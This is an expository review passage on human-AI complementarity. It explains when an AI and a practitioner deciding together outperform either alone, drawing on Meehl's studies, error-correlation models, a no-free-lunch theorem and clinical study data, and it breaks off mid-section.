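# Complementarity between human and AI decision-making: when AI should assist practitioners and when it should replace them

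## What complementarity means and how it is measured

Human-AI complementarity occurs when a person and an AI system, deciding together, do better than either would alone. Researchers study it mostly in work that involves judging cases, such as when a radiologist reads a scan, a judge rules on bail, or a social worker decides whether a child is in danger. An organisation can bring AI into such work in two basic ways. Under *augmentation*, AI assists a practitioner (a trained person who makes decisions about others as part of their job), who still makes the decision. Under *automation*, the AI decides without a practitioner reviewing each case. The choice is especially contested in care-based professions, such as nursing, therapy, teaching and social work, where the relationship with the person served is part of the service.

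People debating whether AI should assist or replace practitioners often conflate three questions: whether AI helps the practitioner, whether the practitioner and the AI together beat the AI alone, and whether a human should decide anyway for reasons other than accuracy. AI can improve a practitioner's decisions without the pair beating the AI alone. Even when the answer to both of the first two questions is no, there can be good reasons for a human to decide.

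### Three performances, two comparisons

An experimenter who wants to test for complementarity needs three measurements on the same task: how well humans do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the test in terms of loss, which is any measure of error where lower is better. Complementarity holds on a set of cases when

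L(pair) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

Complementarity requires a human and an AI to make less error together than the more accurate of the two makes alone. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, split this requirement into two conditions: final decisions must be right more often than the human's alone, and more often than the AI's alone. They call the result synergy, while Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, call it complementary team performance.

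Two examples show why both conditions matter. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying images of birds.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Against the human | Against the AI |
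|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +17 points |

AI helped people in both tasks, and helped them more with the hotel reviews, but only the bird images show complementarity. A website that must keep human reviewers, perhaps because the law requires it, gains 14 points by giving them the AI. If the website were free to use the AI alone, it would lose 4 points by keeping the reviewers involved.

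To explain why the two tasks came out differently, Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it, so their interventions do harm, while people who are better than the AI know when to keep their own answer. The three accuracies are equally consistent with another explanation, that people and the AI made mistakes on the same reviews but on different birds. Only a record of who was wrong on each case could distinguish the two explanations.

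Vaccaro and colleagues use "human augmentation" to mean that humans assisted by AI perform better than humans alone. But "augmentation" also commonly means any arrangement in which AI assists a human decision-maker. In that second sense, a hospital can augment its doctors with a tool that makes their decisions worse. "Gain over the human alone" is a clearer name for the improvement.

Many experiments cannot test for complementarity because they did not measure the AI's performance alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, and only 171 of them came with a score for the AI alone. A trial that compares doctors with AI to doctors without it can show that the doctors do better with AI, but not whether they do better than the AI alone.

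Researchers also choose what counts as working "alone". *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes an experiment on stock ordering in which all three arms started from the recommendation of a conventional optimisation algorithm. In the "human-only" arm a person worked from that recommendation, in the "AI-only" arm a language model did, and in the team arm the language model passed its proposal to a person. The experiment measured all three performances and found complementarity, with the teams scoring 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 of the better of the other two arms. But the people in the "human-only" arm already had an algorithm's help, so a manager whose staff order stock by intuition could not tell from this result how much they would gain.

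### Hedges' g

A gap of four points can arise by chance in a small experiment, so researchers pool many experiments. They then face the problem that one team measured percentage accuracy, another minutes per case and a third marks out of twenty. Hedges' g puts such results on one scale by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

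g = J × (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation.

J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples, where the raw ratio tends to come out too large.

Suppose nurses with an AI tool average 75 on a test, nurses without it average 70, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10. Then g is about 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect. If the standard deviation were 20, the same five-point difference would give a g of about 0.25, a small effect, because the difference would be smaller relative to the ordinary variation between nurses. For measures where lower is better, such as error rates, analysts flip the sign so that a positive g always means the group named first did better.

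An experiment that measures the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together gives two values of g that matter for complementarity. One compares the combination with the human alone, and the other compares it with the better of the human and the AI. In both of their pooled analyses, Vaccaro and colleagues found that the first value was positive on average and the second was negative, the same pattern as with the hotel reviews.

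The common scale measures each effect relative to the spread within its group, so a g of 0.5 in crowdworkers labelling pictures and a g of 0.5 in oncologists reading scans can represent different absolute effects. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that standardising does not make gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality equivalent in practice.

### Calibration and automation bias

Knowing how sure an adviser is helps a person decide how much weight to give the advice. An adviser is *calibrated* when stated probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. Suppose a system estimates patients' chances of returning to hospital within a month, and it gives a hundred of them a 30% chance. If about thirty return, the system is calibrated at that level. If sixty return, a doctor who relies on the estimate will send too many people home. By the same test, a doctor who is "90% sure" on a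 hundred occasions and right on seventy of them is overconfident.

A system can be calibrated without being informative. If 30% of all patients return, a system that assigns every patient a 30% chance of returning is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't distinguish patients who are more likely to return from those who are less likely to.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong. A nurse correctly works out a dose of 5 milligrams, the software recommends 50, and the nurse gives 50. Campagner and colleagues list eight possible combinations for a case, because the human's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong. They associate automation bias with the combination in which only the human's first judgment was right. They also list its counterpart, in which the AI was right but the human stuck to a wrong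 first judgment.

A wrong decision after wrong advice is not enough to show automation bias, since the nurse might have got the dose wrong without any software. To identify the bias, the experimenter has to record what the practitioner thought before the advice appeared, and few organisations outside the laboratory keep such a record. Advice can also be beneficial overall even when it causes automation bias. If it corrects twelve of a doctor's errors in a hundred cases and causes four new ones through automation bias, the doctor still makes eight fewer errors.

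### Meehl's question and the broken leg

The comparison of human and mechanical judgment is older than the term "artificial intelligence". In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a specialist's informal judgment or a fixed rule built from past outcomes gives better forecasts about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend if released or an applicant will do well at law school. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) explains that Meehl limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible answers and required that the clinician and the formula have the same information. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

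Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. The excerpts in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* show that some of these studies gave the humans an advantage. In one, counsellors at the University of Minnesota predicted the grades of 162 new students using an interview, a personality inventory and several other tests, while a clerk put two numbers, school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation. The counsellors did no better than the clerk. Meehl was cautious about generalizing these results, noting that almost all the studies concerned reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training.

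A later meta-analysis, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, supported the finding over a wider range of 136 comparisons. According to Recht's summary, mechanical methods did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were within about five points of each other in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%.

These comparisons test the human alone against the formula alone, not the two together. One study that Meehl reviewed also tested the combination. Fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 students, and eleven of them were less accurate than a two-variable equation. Counsellors who knew the equation's answer when they made their forecasts still tended to do worse than the equation, though the difference was of borderline significance. Poor forecasters did as well as good ones once they could use the equation.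 So the equation helped the weaker counsellors, but the counsellors' judgement did not improve on the equation. The hotel-review study found the same pattern some seventy years later.

Meehl also gave the best-known reason to expect better predictions from combining human judgment with a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this will put the chance near zero, but the formula still gives 90% because it doesn't account for broken legs. A "broken leg" now means any rare, decisive fact that a person can see and the formula leaves out.

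Meehl accepted that clinicians notice such things, but they also see broken legs that are not there. Suppose a formula is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a clinician overrules it in eight. The pair will be right in 92 cases if the clinician is right in five of the eight, but in only 88 if the clinician is right in three. Because the clinician may feel equally sure either way, Meehl insisted on counting how often such exceptions turn out to be correct, and wrote that on this question "always the actuary will have the final word."

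Recht argues that this contest was rigged from the start, in a sense that can be made exact. Suppose that a judge scores forecasts by their average, and that everyone with the same recorded data must receive the same forecast. Let q be the share of people with a given record who go on to reoffend. Under a common scoring rule, the Brier score, a forecast p costs (p − 1)² if the person reoffends and p² if not, so the average cost for that group is

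q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p².

This is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.3, the average loss is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.3, 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 0. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, which is a statistic. Once both sides agree to score forecasts by averages over fixed data, the clinician can at best match the ideal formula.

The argument explains a lot, but it assumes a formula that has the true rates. A real formula estimates them from old records, and Recht points out that these estimates become outdated as populations change. The argument also shows that complementarity is possible when the two sides don't have the same data, as in the broken-leg case. Hemmer and colleagues name such differences in information, along with differences in ability, as the two main sources of complementarity.

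### What accuracy leaves out

Even complete accuracy figures may not be enough to determine who should decide, partly because some errors are worse than others. Suppose an AI screening 1,000 scans raises 35 false alarms and misses 5 cancers, while the AI and a radiologist together raise 49 false alarms and miss 1. The AI alone makes fewer errors (40 against 50), but if a missed cancer is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, its errors do 535 units of harm and the pair's do 149. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that keeping humans in a process may be worthwhile if they catch rare, very harmful errors, even where the AI is cheaper and more accurate on average. They also urge researchers to report time and money. If a pair gains one point of accuracy but takes three times as long per patient, the clinic may end up with a longer waiting list and worse care overall.

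Ferrario and colleagues add that complementarity is a relative standard. A human who is right 30% of the time and an AI that is right 35% of the time achieve it by reaching 38% together, but nobody should rely on a pair that is wrong 62% of the time. No pair can outperform a perfect AI, so a process without complementarity is not necessarily bad. A pair can also do better on average while doing worse than either partner for some group of people. And the way a pair reaches its higher score may exhaust the human who monitors the system, or undermine accountability or patients' trust.

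Accountability is separate from accuracy. A parent who loses custody of a child may want someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, and a lower error rate does not provide that person. In the care-based professions, the relationship between practitioner and client also matters. In 1986 Meehl dismissed a version of this objection, that forecasting a person's behaviour with an equation treats the person as a thing. He wrote that feeling warmer to the forecaster was "a shabby excuse indeed" for using a less accurate method at ten times the price.

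This reply is hard to rebut when the task is forecasting. If the task is to predict which patients will attempt suicide, patients are better off with the more accurate prediction. But a therapist who has the prediction still has to treat the patient, and Meehl's studies compared only forecasts.

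## Theory: which patterns of error let a combination win

A practitioner and an AI can together do better than either alone only if each is right on some cases where the other is wrong, and if the final decision follows the right one often enough. Several groups of theorists have tried to define these two requirements exactly.

### Different strengths on different types of case

Suppose half of a clinic's cases are type A and half are type B, and the doctor is better at type A and the AI at type B. The table gives error rates for the doctor alone, the AI alone, and several ways of combining them. A human weight of 50% could mean, for example, that a coin toss decides whose answer is used.

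| | Type A | Type B | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| AI alone | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Each case goes to whichever is better at its type | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Human weight 50% on every case | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Human weight 75% on type A, 25% on type B | 15% | 17.5% | 16.25% |
| Human weight 25% on type A, 75% on type B | 25% | 32.5% | 28.75% |

The doctor and the AI are the same in every row, but combining them can halve the AI's error rate or do worse than either of them alone.

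Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, analyse combinations of this kind. Their model divides cases into types, with a constant error rate for the human and for the algorithm on each type. It assumes that the pair's error rate on each type lies between those two rates. They prove that a fixed weight never produces complementarity, because the pair's overall error rate is then a weighted average of the two members' rates (here 25% and 20%), which cannot be lower than the smaller one. They also prove that complementarity is impossible if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. Within this model, a hospital whose AI outperforms its radiologists on every kind of scan cannot gain accuracy by keeping them involved.

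When the AI has the lower average error, the pair wins exactly when

(H − A) × average of w < Cov(w, a − h).

H and A are the average error rates of the human and the AI, h and a are their error rates on a given type, and w is the human's weight on that type. Cov is the covariance, which is large here if the human has more weight on the types where the AI does comparatively badly. With weights of 75% and 25%, the left side is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points and the right side is 6.25 points, so the pair's error rate is 3.75 points lower than the AI's. Weights of 60% and 40% would only match the AI's 20% error rate, so a slight lean towards the better member is not enough to beat the AI.

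A combination can outperform both its members even when both find the same type of case harder. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease, and both do worse on the first of two equally common types, perhaps blurred images. The doctors are off by 1.48 grades on the first type and 0.02 on the second, and the algorithm by 0.53 and 0.47. A combination that gives the doctors a weight of 25% on the first type and 75% on the second is off by 0.45 on average, against 0.75 for the doctors and 0.50 for the algorithm. It gains because the difference between the two types is much larger for the doctors than for the algorithm.

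In this model, complementarity always leaves at least one type of case no better off than under the human alone. In the clinic, weights of 75% and 25% raise the error rate for type A patients from 10% to 15%, and even perfect routing leaves it at 10%. If type A patients mostly belong to one ethnic group, the clinic's overall improvement comes with worse care for that group. The result depends on the assumption that the pair never beats both members within a type. If doctors and AI corrected each other's mistakes on type A, those patients could gain too.

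### Error correlation

Sorting cases into types requires knowing the types. Another approach is to measure *error correlation*, the extent to which the human and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimated a closely related quantity for people and image-recognition software. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and distorted each one at four levels of noise. A group of 145 people made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five neural networks classified the same pictures and gave a probability for every category.

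In Steyvers and colleagues' model, the person and the machine each form a hidden score for every category. The right category's score is higher on average, but noise can give a wrong category the highest score. The correlation between the person's and the machine's scores for the same category is called ρ. Steyvers and colleagues used pictures with known answers to estimate the strength of the person's and the machine's signals, the meaning of the confidence ratings, and ρ. For a new picture, they used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to find the category that best accounted for both responses.

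When two members are equally accurate, combining them multiplies the strength of the signal by

√(2 / (1 + ρ)).

At ρ = 1 this factor is 1 and the second member adds nothing. If there are only two possible answers and each member is right 80% of the time, the best combination is right about 82% of the time when ρ is 0.7, 84% when it is 0.4, and 88% when it is 0. Steyvers and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 for two people, 0.65 to 0.75 for two machines, and only about 0.4 for a person and a machine. A machine could therefore be a more useful partner for a person than a second person who is somewhat more accurate than the machine.

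Steyvers and colleagues call a human-machine pair complementary if it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This differs from testing whether the pair beats each of its members alone. A very accurate machine gains more from a second accurate machine than from a much weaker human, so only pairs within a narrow range of accuracy differences passed their test. Outside that range, a weaker human could still improve on a single machine. The paper is sometimes cited as showing that complementarity requires a human and an AI of similar accuracy, but that result depends on its definition of complementarity.

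Confidence ratings also helped. On the noisiest pictures, accuracy rose from 63.6% when combinations used only the members' answers to 74.8% when they also used both members' confidence and a record of which categories each tended to confuse. Most of this gain came from the machines' probabilities, probably because they covered all 16 categories, while a person rated confidence only in the chosen one.

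These gains show how much information the two sets of answers contained, but not that people can extract it, since software combined the answers and the participants never saw the machines' answers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) examines a simpler Bayesian method, which adjusts the machine's probabilities using a table of how often the human confuses one category with another. When the human and the machine predict from the same features, this method can make the combined probabilities too extreme because it treats the human's answer as new evidence.

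### A claimed limit on correlation

It would be useful to have a number above which combining is pointless. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found one. They argue that if the error correlation reaches a threshold, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. When both members have the same accuracy a, their formula for the threshold reduces to

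a² / (1 − a).

At chance level, where a = 0.5, the formula gives a limit of 0.5. Guo and colleagues describe the limit as roughly equal to a and state that the formula is exact only near chance. They then give a limit of 0.8 for two members who are each right 80% of the time, but the formula gives 3.2. No correlation can exceed 1, so the formula rules nothing out when accuracy is above about 62%.

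The 0.8 limit is also wrong because a combination can beat both members at a higher error correlation. Suppose that in 100 cases both members are right on 78, both are wrong on 18, only the human is right on 2 and only the AI is right on 2. Each is right 80% of the time, and their error correlation is 0.875. If the more confident member is right in three of the four disagreements, a rule that follows the more confident member gets 81 cases right, compared with 80 for either member alone.

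In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason to doubt any such ceiling. They treat evidence as a collection of cues and define information overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the human already has. They prove that someone who weights both sources correctly is never less accurate than either source alone, and is strictly more accurate unless one source already has all of the other's evidence. For two equally capable members, their formula reduces to the factor given above, with the overlap in place of ρ. The gain shrinks steadily as overlap rises, but two members who are each right 80% of the time and share 90% of their cues could still reach about 80.6% together.

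Guo and colleagues' data fit this gradual pattern. Across 4,000 human-machine pairs drawn from the photograph study, the average gain was 4.2 points for pairs below their threshold and 0.3 points for pairs above it, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This is evidence that highly correlated errors leave little to gain, but it does not prove that a gain is impossible. A gain of half a point may well not be worth a practitioner's time.

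Correct weighting is hard to achieve, however. People often treat advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on what they already know, an error called correlation neglect. A human-AI pair that makes this error can do worse than the human alone.

### When nobody knows how good the AI is

Correct weighting also requires knowing how accurate the AI is, and organisations often introduce a system before they know this. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a scientist who uses a language model to forecast the results of experiments. She can easily collect hundreds of its forecasts and compare them with her own, but she has to run the experiments to learn which forecasts were right. Byun and Wilder ask when she can be certain that using the model's forecasts will reduce her average squared error, for every level of model quality she considers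 possible.

If the model's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with hers, she needs only some minimum assurance that its forecasts tend to rise and fall with the truth. If the errors may be positively correlated, she is guaranteed an improvement only when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in her forecasts that is noise).

Here γ is the largest covariance between her errors and the model's that she considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's forecasts and the truth. If a quarter of the variance in her forecasts is noise, δ must be more than four times γ. For a better forecaster, with only 5% noise, it must be more than twenty times γ. So the people who are best at a task have the least reason to rely on an untested AI that shares their errors. The gain is also guaranteed only over the human alone, not over the AI alone.

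Byun and Wilder then measured error correlation for OpenAI's 2025 models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation with human errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions with 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on 43 social science survey experiments. They tried prompts that told the model to correct likely human errors, to argue against the obvious view or to attend to neglected information. The correlation became negative only when they asked for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments, where it fell to −0.34. The combined forecast's squared error was then about 6% lower than that of human forecasts that had received an optimal statistical adjustment.

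The figure of 0.96 may overstate how many blind spots people and models share. A yes-or-no event scores 0 or 1, so two forecasters who answer 50% to every question always make identical errors. Their errors have a correlation of 1 even though neither holds a false belief. The survey experiments are less prone to this problem because their forecasts were of effect sizes.

### Why calibrated probabilities are not enough

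Suppose a doctor and an AI each state a calibrated probability, and a deterministic rule turns the two numbers into a yes-or-no answer. The rule might average them, or follow whichever is further from 50%. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any such rule will, in some situations, get fewer answers right than both the doctor and the AI, unless it in effect always follows the same one.

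For example, a clinic might have 17 patients and predict that a patient is ill if the average of the two probabilities is above 50%.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives five patients a 40% chance of illness, and two of them are ill. The AI gives fifteen patients an 80% chance, and twelve of them are ill. The doctor alone would misclassify the two ill patients in the second row, and the AI alone would misclassify the three healthy ones. The averaging rule predicts illness for everybody, so it makes the same three errors as the AI, one more than the doctor.

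If a second clinic has the roles reversed, the doctor makes three errors there, the AI two and the averaging rule three. Over both clinics, the doctor and the AI each make five errors and the rule makes six. The rule is wrong whenever one member gives 40% and the other 80%, and no one could tell this from the two probabilities alone.

The general proof follows the same plan. A rule that doesn't always follow the doctor must override the doctor at some pair of probabilities, and likewise for the AI. For each of these pairs, Peng and colleagues construct a population in which the rule's answer is wrong for the patients who receive exactly those probabilities. To keep each member calibrated, they add the right number of patients whom that member cannot distinguish from the first group but whom the other member classifies with certainty. In a population built around overriding the doctor, the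 rule does worse than the doctor and no better than the AI. Mixing it with a population built around overriding the AI gives one in which the rule is worse than both. They handle probabilities of exactly 50% with a separate argument.

The theorem leaves room for one kind of rule, which follows the AI except where the doctor is certain. This is safe because a calibrated member who gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% is always right. It supports a division of labour in which one member decides and the other steps in only to fix obvious errors, as in Meehl's broken-leg cases. A doctor who is 95% sure cannot safely overrule the AI. If the doctor is right about 95 of 100 such patients, the AI may disagree only on the other five, and then the doctor is wrong in every disagreement. For the same reason, a doctor's feeling of certainty helps only if it is never mistaken.

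Peng and colleagues identify two ways to avoid the result. The first is for the human and the AI to err independently. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them if each is more likely right than wrong and they err independently. But no one can guarantee that a doctor and an AI will err independently when they look at the same scan. The second is to learn from past cases how the human and the AI behave together, including who tends to be right when they disagree. Deferral methods, which use a rule to send each case to either the AI or a human, rely on such records.

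The theorem concerns guarantees, so it doesn't show that averaging usually fails. The two clinics above are contrived, and a hospital might never encounter anything like them. The result also applies only when answers are scored as right or wrong. If the score is the squared error of the probabilities, the average of two forecasts is never worse than the worse forecast. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to questions with more than two answers. The theorem does establish that a hospital cannot rely on separate accuracy and calibration reports for its doctors and its AI. It needs data on the doctors and the AI for the same patients.

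### Counting who corrects whom

Campagner and colleagues provide a way to analyse such data. In four of their eight combinations of right and wrong, the human and the AI disagree:

| Who was right | Final decision follows the human | Final decision follows the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human rightly kept | AI wrongly followed |
| AI | AI wrongly rejected | AI rightly followed |

*Human correction* holds when "human rightly kept" is more common than "AI wrongly rejected", meaning that when the final decision follows the human over the AI, the human is right more than half the time. *Algorithmic correction* holds when "AI rightly followed" is more common than "AI wrongly followed".

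Campagner and colleagues prove that if the final decision always keeps an answer on which the human and the AI agree, complementarity occurs exactly when both kinds of correction hold. The pair's answer can differ from the AI's only when the human and the AI disagree and the final decision does not follow the AI. The pair gains one correct answer over the AI each time it rightly keeps the human's judgment, and loses one each time it wrongly rejects the AI's. The same reasoning applies to the comparison with the human, using the cases in which the decision follows the AI.

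The theorem makes no assumptions about psychology or error distributions, so it is hard to dispute. However, it cannot forecast anything by itself, because the counts exist only after people have made their final decisions. It is useful for locating the problem when a human-AI pair falls short.

Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven clinical studies. In each one, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then made a final decision.

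| Study | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Human rightly kept | AI wrongly rejected | AI rightly followed | AI wrongly followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | 71 | 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | 376 | 75 |
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | 46 | 21 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | 184 | 61 |
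| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | 827 | 540 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | 174 | 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | 38 | 5 |

Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, and in each one the clinicians improved on their own first judgments. Human correction held only in the last three, the same three that showed complementarity. In the knee MRI study, radiologists who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. In the colorectal study, endoscopists who kept their own answer were right 954 times and wrong 251 times, and the pair did better than either the endoscopists or the AI alone.

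The colorectal study doesn't quite meet the theorem's condition, because the endoscopists sometimes changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed. They corrected a shared error 245 times and replaced a shared right answer with a wrong one 173 times. A second theorem covers this case, since it requires only that such changes do at least as much good as harm. In the X-ray study, such changes corrected 10 errors and introduced 16, but the gains from other corrections outweighed this loss.

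The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies and less accurate in the three successful ones. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians in the unsuccessful studies overruled the AI too often: they kept their first answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements and were wrong in most of the cases where they did so. Campagner and colleagues call the accuracy pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from intervening, which doesn't fit these counts.

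The counts also show how well clinicians chose when to keep their own answer. In the knee MRI study, the radiologist was right in 44% of all disagreements and in 46% of those where they held firm, so their choice of when to do so was hardly better than chance. The colorectal endoscopists were right in 58% of all disagreements but in 79% of those where they held firm. Both their greater accuracy and their better selection contributed to the result. The ulcerative colitis study shows that accuracy can account for most of a gain. Its clinicians were right in 55% of all disagreements and in 59% of those where they held firm, which was still enough for a small gain.

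Low error correlation did not distinguish the successes from the failures. Calculated from the same counts, the correlation was about 0.04 in the knee MRI study, where the pair lost to the AI, and about 0.36 in the colorectal study, where the pair won. In the knee study, the radiologists and the AI made very different mistakes, but the radiologists couldn't tell which of them was wrong in a given case.

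Combinations also succeeded despite automation bias. The colorectal endoscopists abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one 540 times, about 5% of their decisions. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone, even though clinicians whose first judgment was wrong rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it (345 times versus 174).

The seven studies are a thin basis for general conclusions. Five used a simulated AI, which may err on different cases than a real product would. Both studies that used real AI showed complementarity. In three studies, the stated numbers of clinicians and cases don't match the number of decisions in the tables. In one, seven surgeons reading 12 spinal X-rays would make 84 decisions, but the table covers 288.

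The same records show how much accuracy the pairs left unused. In the knee MRI study, either the radiologist or the AI was right in 95% of cases, while the pair reached 77%. In the colorectal study the figures were 87% and 80%. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) requires a pair to beat a perfect chooser, which picks the better of the two answers in every case. Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's can therefore never count as complementarity, because it can at best equal this benchmark. A pair could beat it on numerical estimates, for instance by averaging a doctor's guess of 40 and an AI's guess of 60 when the truth is 50. The benchmark is useful for measuring wasted potential, but it is too strict for deciding whether to keep a practitioner involved, because a hospital that removes its radiologists gets the AI's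 80% accuracy rather than the perfect chooser's 95%.

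## Theory: how people use advice, and when to share, divide or automate decisions

A practitioner who can't tell when the AI is right will lose much of the benefit of its advice, and may do worse with the advice than without it. An organisation can respond by helping practitioners use the advice better, by withholding it, by dividing the cases between practitioners and AI, or by letting the AI decide them all. The best response depends on how much the advice adds to what the practitioner already knows, and on how well the practitioner uses it.

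### What advice is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, measure these two things separately. They define the value of a signal, which is any source of information, as the most that it could reduce expected loss if someone used it perfectly:

v(S) = lowest expected loss with no signal − lowest expected loss with S.

Let H be what a doctor knows about a patient and A the AI's recommendation. The *marginal value* of the AI is what it adds to the doctor's knowledge:

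v(A | H) = v(A and H together) − v(H).

Benchmarks measure v(A), which can be a poor guide to v(A | H). An AI that summarises an X-ray may be very accurate and still add almost nothing for an expert who has already read it.

Advice can also be worth more in combination than alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones, and they err independently. If only one of the two assessments is known, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of being ill. A patient flagged by both has an 83% chance. If doctors treat only patients who are more likely ill than not, neither flag would lead to treatment by itself, so each is worthless alone. Together they identify about half of the ill patients.

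These values assume perfect use. Amin and colleagues prove that for squared error and some other common measures of loss,

loss of human alone − loss of human with AI = v(A | H) − penalty.

The penalty is the average gap between the human's decisions and the best decisions possible with the same information. Advice therefore does harm exactly when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

The equation holds for every kind of misuse, from blind trust to stubbornness, but it can't predict the size of the penalty. It also compares the assisted human with an unassisted one who uses their own knowledge perfectly. Real practitioners don't, so the equation can understate how much AI helps them.

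### Counting the same evidence twice

To predict the penalty, Amin and colleagues model people's mistakes as correlation neglect, the error of treating overlapping evidence as independent.

Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a disease. A blood test is positive for 90 of the 100 ill patients and for 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so a patient with a positive test has a 50% chance of being ill. The doctor knows this, and then consults an AI whose only input is the same test result. The AI also reports 50%.

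The AI's report gives her no new information, but it feels like confirmation. A positive test multiplies the odds of illness by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. If she treats the AI's report as a second positive test, she multiplies the odds by nine again and reaches 9:1, or 90%. If she operates on everyone whose risk is above 80%, she will now operate on all 180 patients who tested positive, even though 90 of them are healthy.

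Her average squared error for these patients rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The marginal value of the advice is zero, and the penalty of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16 accounts for the whole increase.

### What happens as AI improves

Most AI systems share some of the practitioner's evidence and add some of their own. Amin and colleagues represent the evidence as many small, equally informative cues. Let the doctor have h cues and the AI a cues, of which they share s, so that the information overlap is s / a, and let general background knowledge be worth b cues. The average squared errors are then proportional to:

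- 1 / (b + h) for the doctor alone;
- 1 / (b + a) for the AI alone;
- 1 / T + 2s / T² for a doctor who uses the AI but neglects the correlation, where T = b + h + a.

T is the number of cues the doctor thinks she has. The term with s is the loss from the overlap, which includes both the information missing because some cues are duplicates and the harm from counting those cues twice.

The table applies these formulas to a doctor with 100 cues and background knowledge worth another 100. Errors are scaled so that the doctor alone scores 50, and lower is better.

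| AI's cues | Doctor alone | AI alone | Together, 40% overlap | Together, 70% overlap | Together, 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 46.4 | 51.2 | 54.4 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 48.9 | 53.3 |
| 110 | 50.0 | 47.6 | 41.4 | 48.3 | 52.9 |
| 200 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 35.0 | – | – |

The last two cells are empty because the AI would have to share more cues than the doctor has.

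With 40% overlap, even a weak AI helps the doctor, and the two together outperform either alone until the AI has about 171 cues. Beyond that point, the AI does better alone than with the doctor. The same shift from complementarity to automation occurs whenever overlap is below 50%.

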